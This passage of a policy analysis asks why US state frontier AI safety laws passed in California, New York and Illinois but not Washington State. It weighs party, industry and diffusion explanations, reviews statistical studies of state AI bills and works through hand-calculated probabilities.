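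There is little evidence of pressure from Microsoft and Amazon, although it is an obvious possibility. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which counts Amazon among its members, opposed SB 6284 in its *Written Comments on WA SB 6284* (2026). It argued that companies update software weekly or daily and could not afford a risk assessment for every substantial change, and that the costs would protect large companies while bankrupting startups. These comments came from a national trade association and addressed a different kind of bill, so they do not show that either local company discouraged legislators from filing a frontier bill.

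HB 2225 also makes a general industry veto hard to believe, since a legislature afraid of its technology companies would probably not have let chatbot users sue them. Wiener was not deterred in California, which has even more labs. Microsoft and Amazon may still have had influence in private, but nothing in the public record suggests that it was the main cause.

The budget explains even less. A state short of money might well avoid a bill that requires new staff, and SB 6284 died in Ways and Means. But HB 1170, which the attorney general must enforce, went through the same committee a few weeks later and passed, more likely because it had the governor's support. A frontier law on California's model would also cost the state relatively little, since developers do most of the work and only the largest have to comply.

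Other priorities are a better explanation. Ferguson wanted action on misinformation, the task force had recommended rules on high-risk systems and training data, and parents wanted protection for children. Members were also working on surveillance in schools, data centres, and people's right to control AI copies of their likeness, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026). The legislature meets for only 60 days in even-numbered years. Members who wanted to work on AI already had several prepared proposals, and someone would have had to argue that a frontier bill should come first.

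That points to the diffusion explanation. Washington State has no known counterpart to Wiener or Alex Bores, and Encode and Secure AI Project are not known to have campaigned there. If frontier bills depend on advocates and willing sponsors, a rich Democratic state full of software engineers can go without one while Nebraska gets one. But this explanation is partly circular without independent evidence of why the advocates went elsewhere. They may have left Washington State alone because they expected its companies to resist, or because they had too little money to campaign everywhere.

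The industry explanation can also account for Washington State if its supporters define industry more narrowly. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and software to businesses, and neither had a model above the 10^26 threshold in CSIS's count. Under this definition, frontier bills begin near the lab researchers around San Francisco Bay, and technology jobs in general have little effect. This fits California and Washington State well but does not explain New York.

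### A privacy bill that succeeded elsewhere

A law does not always pass in the state where its idea began. In 2019 Washington State legislators introduced a data privacy bill that became a model for more than 20 other states. Washington has still not passed it, according to Kaste (2026), in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. The bill failed both because companies thought it too strict and because some Democrats thought it too weak, and one recurring dispute was whether individuals should be able to sue.

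The privacy case shows more clearly than any frontier bill that a bill can originate in one state and become law in others. A state with large technology companies produced an influential text, and states with fewer such companies enacted it. The same might have happened with California's frontier bills if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois could then have become the first states with frontier laws, using ideas from California's vetoed bills.

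Politicians in Washington State have since taken up catastrophic risk, but they have sought action from Congress. In September 2026, Attorney General Nick Brown and 25 other attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders for federal oversight and international cooperation to deal with AI systems that escape human control (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*). In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic US senator from the state, proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing of advanced AI (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

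Having Microsoft and Amazon as constituents did not deter either of them, which is further evidence against a veto by local industry. Brown is already pressing legislators to try again on privacy when they return in January 2027, and he could ask them for a frontier bill too. Washington State would then have a prominent sponsor and three enacted laws to copy, and its companies would finally have to take a public position.

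## What statistical studies of state AI bills can show

A single state such as Washington can't show whether party, industry or advocacy matters most. Statistical studies compare all 50 states at once and can hold some of their differences constant. But to get enough cases, researchers count AI bills of every kind, so their results mostly describe laws on subjects such as deepfakes, task forces and automated decisions.

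### The early baseline

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. It uses a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) database that listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law.

To study which states acted and when, the researchers used an event-history model, a method also used in medicine to study how long patients survive. Each state has one observation per year, coded 1 if it passed its first AI law that year and 0 if it had not yet passed one. States drop out of the data after their first law. The model then estimates how each characteristic of a state changes the odds that it will act in a given year. In a second version, states stayed in the data after their first law and could adopt more.

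Parinandi and colleagues included four measures of party or ideology in their model: Democratic trifectas, the governor's party, the average ideology of legislators, and Trump's share of the vote. The economic measures were income per person, unemployment, inflation and the state's share of US economic activity. They also included education, life expectancy, legislative professionalism, the number of earlier AI bills, the year, and whether a neighbouring or ideologically similar state had already acted. They ran a similar analysis of which states introduced AI bills. In a supplement, they scored how far bills advanced, from 0 for no bill to 4 for the governor's approval.

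| Characteristic | Enacting an AI law | Introducing an AI bill | How far bills advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | More likely (10% level) | No clear effect | Further (10% level) |
| Larger share of US economy | More likely (10% level) | No clear effect | Further (1% level) |
| Higher vote share for Trump | No clear effect | Less likely (5% level) | Less far (5% level) |
| Higher unemployment | Less likely (5% level) | Less likely (1% level) | Less far (1% level) |
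| Higher inflation | Less likely (1% level) | Less likely (10% level) | Less far (1% level) |
| Neighbouring or similar state had acted | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The percentages are significance levels. At the 10% level, a characteristic with no effect would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. Most researchers want 5% or lower, so the trifecta result is weak evidence for the party explanation.

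The estimate is also very imprecise. In the main version of the model, a Democratic trifecta multiplied the odds of adopting a first AI law by about nine. But the standard error that Parinandi and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to about 100, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one. One reason is that the model estimates the effects of 15 characteristics from at most 27 laws. A common rule of thumb calls for ten laws per characteristic, or about 150.

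For introductions, the estimated effect of a trifecta was almost zero, but an extra ten percentage points of the vote for Trump was associated with about 70% lower odds of a bill. Parinandi and colleagues infer that introducing AI bills is less partisan than enacting them. That inference is doubtful because Trump's vote share is itself a measure of party. The four measures tend to vary together across states, so a few states can determine which one appears to matter. The results are consistent with party having some effect at both stages, but they can't show whether that effect came from voters, legislators or control of the government.

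The closest measure of local industry in these models is a state's share of the US economy. Parinandi and colleagues included it partly because California and Texas were centres of AI innovation. But it counts oil and farming as well as software, so it mainly measures how big a state is.

One proposed explanation for the results on unemployment and inflation is that legislators do not want to seem to favour a technology that takes people's jobs. The data offer limited support for this. Inflation is measured nationally, so there is only one value per year, or about six in all. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. Both results may partly reflect a few unusual years.

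### How legislators voted

Parinandi and colleagues also analysed 3,003 votes by individual legislators on AI bills. Two coders separated the bills that protected consumers, such as a Colorado bill on government agencies' use of facial recognition, from the rest. Many of the rest promoted economic development, such as a Utah bill to bring universities and companies together on AI projects.

On consumer protection bills, the model predicted a yes vote from 99.8% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans. Conservative ideology lowered support even after controlling for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

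This fits the party explanation, since a frontier bill would probably count as consumer protection under the coders' definition, which included safeguarding the public from misuse of AI. But most Republicans still voted yes. The votes were mainly on final passage, so they exclude bills that party leaders kept off the floor. Two of the 18 consumer protection bills, Washington State's SB 5092 and SB 5693, were operating budgets with AI provisions. Budgets often divide the parties regardless of what they contain about AI, so these two may have widened the gap.

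Early in the study period, AI votes divided the parties less than other votes did, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. The study's results may therefore understate how much party has mattered since. Parinandi himself called the study "already dated" in a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Making AI policy* (2025).

### Combinations of conditions

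A regression estimates how much each characteristic adds on average, while qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) identifies combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. Different combinations can lead to the same outcome. The researcher chooses a few conditions, scores each state on how far it meets them, and lists the combinations that occur. The researcher then keeps the combinations whose states consistently show the outcome and removes any condition that makes no difference. Coverage is the share of the outcome that a combination accounts for.

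Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) suits a small set of cases such as the 50 states. But its results depend on where the researcher sets cut-offs, such as the one for a "rich" state, and it does not estimate how likely a result is to arise by chance.

Two studies that the Brookings Institution published in 2026 used this method. In January, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, analysed 385 AI bills. They looked at each state's age structure, income, poverty, governor's party and the way its electorate leans. Two combinations went with a high number of bills:

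- a young population and a Democratic-leaning electorate
- high income and a Democratic governor

California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington State had both combinations. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut only the second. A Republican-leaning electorate was associated with few bills, as was an old population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

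The six states that had both combinations include all three with full frontier laws, but also Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State, which have none. The study also could not have detected an effect of local industry, because none of its conditions measured industry. High income may partly indicate a technology sector, but it would equally indicate a finance sector.

Some of the classification is questionable too. Denford and colleagues list Virginia under one combination that requires a Republican governor and another that requires a Democratic governor, although the state had a Republican governor throughout the period.

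*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, March 2026) examined the passage of bills, whereas their earlier study examined introduction. It covered 386 bills as they stood on 20 October 2025. Denford and colleagues replaced age with two new conditions: human capital, which includes education and high-tech employment, and the business environment, which covers access to capital, business connections and entrepreneurship. Since few bills had either passed or failed, they looked for the conditions under which bills did not pass.

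| Conditions that went with non-passage, strongest first | Explanation that Denford and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Weak business environment | Few companies press for rules, and few experts testify |
| Low human capital | Legislators have fewer local experts to consult |
| High income and a Democratic-leaning electorate | Powerful technology companies may resist regulation |
| Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate | Republican legislators may block the governor's priorities |

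The results for business and for rich Democratic states seem to conflict, because rich Democratic states often have strong business environments. Both results can hold in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), since bills can stall for different reasons in different places, but it is hard to know what those reasons were.

Denford and colleagues present the explanation about technology companies as speculation ("we speculate"), and they did not measure lobbying or the size of any company. They also suggest that more bills stall in rich states simply because those states produce so many complicated ones. They find fewer failures in states with strong business environments and suggest that companies there help to improve bills. Companies have influenced frontier bills in both ways, in the fight over SB 1047 and the talks over SB 315.

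"Non-passage" is also a loose category because it includes bills that were still pending. New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting Hochul's signature on the date of the study, would have counted as not passed.

The type of bill also affects the results. Of the 114 bills on what Denford and colleagues call responsible governance, 38.6% had passed, compared with 15.5% of transparency bills and an even smaller share of bills protecting individuals. A state can have a high success rate because its legislators propose the types of bills that pass more often.

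### Which bills become law

Other researchers have compared individual bills instead of states. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors and if their sponsor was politically aligned with both the governor and the legislature. The sponsor's party alone did not explain whether a bill passed.

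This changes what the party explanation should predict, because a Republican sponsor has an advantage in Utah similar to a Democrat's in California. If frontier bills followed the same pattern as other AI bills, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 should have had good prospects in Utah, where his party held every branch. Its failure suggests that frontier bills face an obstacle in Republican states that other AI bills do not. Kim found that bills were less likely to pass in states with a higher Republican presidential vote, which might reflect a similar obstacle, though the result covers AI bills in general.

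Kim also comes closest to testing the industry explanation. Bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment, which does not support the idea that local technology companies generally kill AI bills. But testing the narrower version of the industry explanation requires separating lab researchers from other technology workers, and statewide employment figures do not do that.

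Bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies in Kim's analysis, whereas Parinandi and colleagues linked larger economies to adoption. Both findings can be right, because a large state may file many more bills. Suppose legislators in a large state file 100 AI bills and pass 5% of them, while those in a small state file five and pass 20%. The large state enacts five laws and the small one enacts one, even though each bill in the small state was four times as likely to pass. California and New York can therefore lead the country in AI laws even if most of their AI bills fail.

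*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, examined 1,419 bills from 2017 to 2026. Its "hurdle" model first estimates what gets a bill to a floor vote, then what gets it enacted. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while alignment across parties was decisive for enactment.

The frontier bills in Utah and Nebraska fit this division, since both died before a floor vote. Illinois's SB 315 had bipartisan support and became law. But bipartisan support can result from a bill's success as well as contribute to it. A study that counted final co-sponsors would attribute SB 315's passage partly to the Republican senators who signed on afterwards.

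### Why these studies say little about frontier bills

None of these studies isolates frontier bills or measures where the frontier labs are. Parinandi and colleagues' data end a year before Scott Wiener published his outline. The later studies include some frontier bills, but they are a tiny fraction of the total. Even if party strongly affected frontier bills but not other AI bills, an average over hundreds of bills would hardly change. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center's interviewer that states were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem, so his findings may not carry over to bills that treat AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

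Many of the bills counted in such studies do not regulate anything. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. They classified 61.7% as regulatory and found that one in four only set up a task force, study or report. Legislators from either party can vote for a study without imposing any duty on companies, so counting these bills probably makes AI policy look less partisan than it is.

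Trackers disagree on the number of state AI laws. Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, used a database that showed 219 AI laws from 1,065 bills in 2025. MultiState's figures, cited by Institute for Family Studies (2026), show 136 laws from 1,136 bills. The institute found that only 26 of those 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. A researcher using the first database would therefore have about 60% more laws to explain than one using MultiState's, whether or not any of them resembled a frontier law.

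Another problem is confounding. Democratic states often have large technology sectors, so the effects of party and local industry are hard to separate. These states also tend to be richer and more educated, and often have full-time legislatures. The presence of frontier labs is especially hard to study with a regression because it barely varies between states, as nearly all the labs were in California during these years.

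The politics have also changed since most of the data were collected. Brennen found more agreement between the parties on the AI laws of 2026, and a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The data in both Brookings studies end in October 2025, before that shift and before two of the three full frontier laws.

### A worked example

With only three full frontier laws, it is possible to calculate by hand how surprising the party pattern is. In 2026 there were 16 Democratic trifectas, 23 Republican ones and 11 states with divided government, according to Brookings' *In 2026 governor races local issues rival national trend* (2026). Suppose someone drew three states at random from all 50. The chance that the first had a Democratic trifecta would be 16 in 50. If it did, the chance for the second would be 15 in 49, and then 14 in 48 for the third:

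16/50 × 15/49 × 14/48 = 0.029, or about 2.9%

The number of Democratic trifectas changes over time. California and New York acted in 2025, when NCSL (2025) counted 15. Virginia became the sixteenth after that year's elections, according to MultiState. Using the count at the time of each law lowers the probability slightly, to 2.5%. Democrats will have 22 trifectas from January 2027, according to *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027* (Mathis, 2026). The probability of three out of three would then be 7.9%, so a similar run of new laws would be weaker evidence that party explains them.

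The 2.9% is how often three states drawn at random would all be Democratic, not the probability that party is irrelevant. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, but any cause more common in Democratic states could produce the same result.

The same method can test the industry explanation. Not all three states have a frontier lab headquarters, so the test is how often a random draw would include at least as many matching states as the real record does. There is no agreed list for technology sectors, so the last three rows of the table rest on assumptions about which states qualify.

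| Definition | States that fit | Enacting states that fit | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta in 2026 | 16 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Frontier lab headquarters: California only | 1 | 1 | 6.0% |
| Frontier lab headquarters: California and Texas | 2 | 1 | 11.8% |
| Frontier lab headquarters: also Washington State | 3 | 1 | 17.3% |
| Ten largest technology workforces, if all three fit | 10 | 3 | 0.6% |
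| Twenty largest technology workforces, if all three fit | 20 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Ten highest shares of workers in technology, if only California fits | 10 | 1 | 49.6% |

The result for industry therefore ranges from 0.6% to about 50%, depending on how industry is defined. Counting technology workers favours states with large populations, so New York and Illinois are likely to qualify. Measuring those workers as a share of the workforce removes that advantage. Using headquarters gives a result in between, which depends on whether Texas and Washington State qualify. The choice of definition can make industry appear to matter more or less than party.

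Economic size fits the pattern better than party control or local industry alone. California, New York and Illinois are among the five largest state economies, and three states drawn at random would all be in the top five only 0.05% of the time. The other two are Texas and Florida, both under full Republican control when the three states acted. Size and Democratic control together fit exactly, since the three states with full frontier laws are the three largest under full Democratic control. One plausible reason size matters is that a large market gives a state leverage over developers.

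But it is easy to find a neat pattern after seeing the result. The same three states contain the country's three largest cities, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Only one of the 19,600 possible sets of three states has that property, so the calculation would make having one of these cities look far more important than party. Such a figure is convincing only if someone defined the property before knowing which states had acted.

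Counting introduced bills gives more cases, but the result is hardly more secure. Legislators in at least 12 states have introduced frontier bills, if partial ones count, and seven of those states had Democratic trifectas in 2026. A random draw of 12 states would include seven or more Democratic trifectas about 3.2% of the time. One overlooked bill in another state, led by Republicans, would raise that figure to 5.5%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

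### Why copying matters to the calculation

All these figures assume that one state's law doesn't influence another's, but New York and Illinois both borrowed from California's frontier law. The three laws therefore provide less evidence than three independent laws would.

The size of the correction depends on how much California's law influenced the later ones. If New York and Illinois had followed California, there would be only one independent case, and a random state had a 32% chance of having a Democratic trifecta. With two independent cases, the chance that both states had one is 9.8%. The 2.9% figure applies only if all three states acted independently.

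Statistical studies have trouble measuring how much one state's action influences another's. Parinandi and colleagues found no effect from a neighbouring or ideologically similar state having acted first. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) reports on a model that compares states in pairs, and likewise finds that economic capacity and professional institutions drove adoption but geographic proximity did not. Neither result rules out copying among frontier bills, which has spread from California to New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, none of which borders California.

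Parinandi also warned in the interview that if two states work on the same idea at the same time, the model will treat the one that finishes later as a follower. He said that states were not yet passing copycat laws on AI. Seven weeks later, a Massachusetts committee filed its near-copy of California's SB 53.

If Democratic legislators mainly copy other Democratic states, a first law in California makes laws in other Democratic states more likely, even if the parties do not differ much over the policy. But Fiefia's bill in Utah shows that legislators can also copy text from the other party. Copying can explain why similar bills appeared in Utah and Massachusetts, but not why the only full laws so far are in Democratic states.
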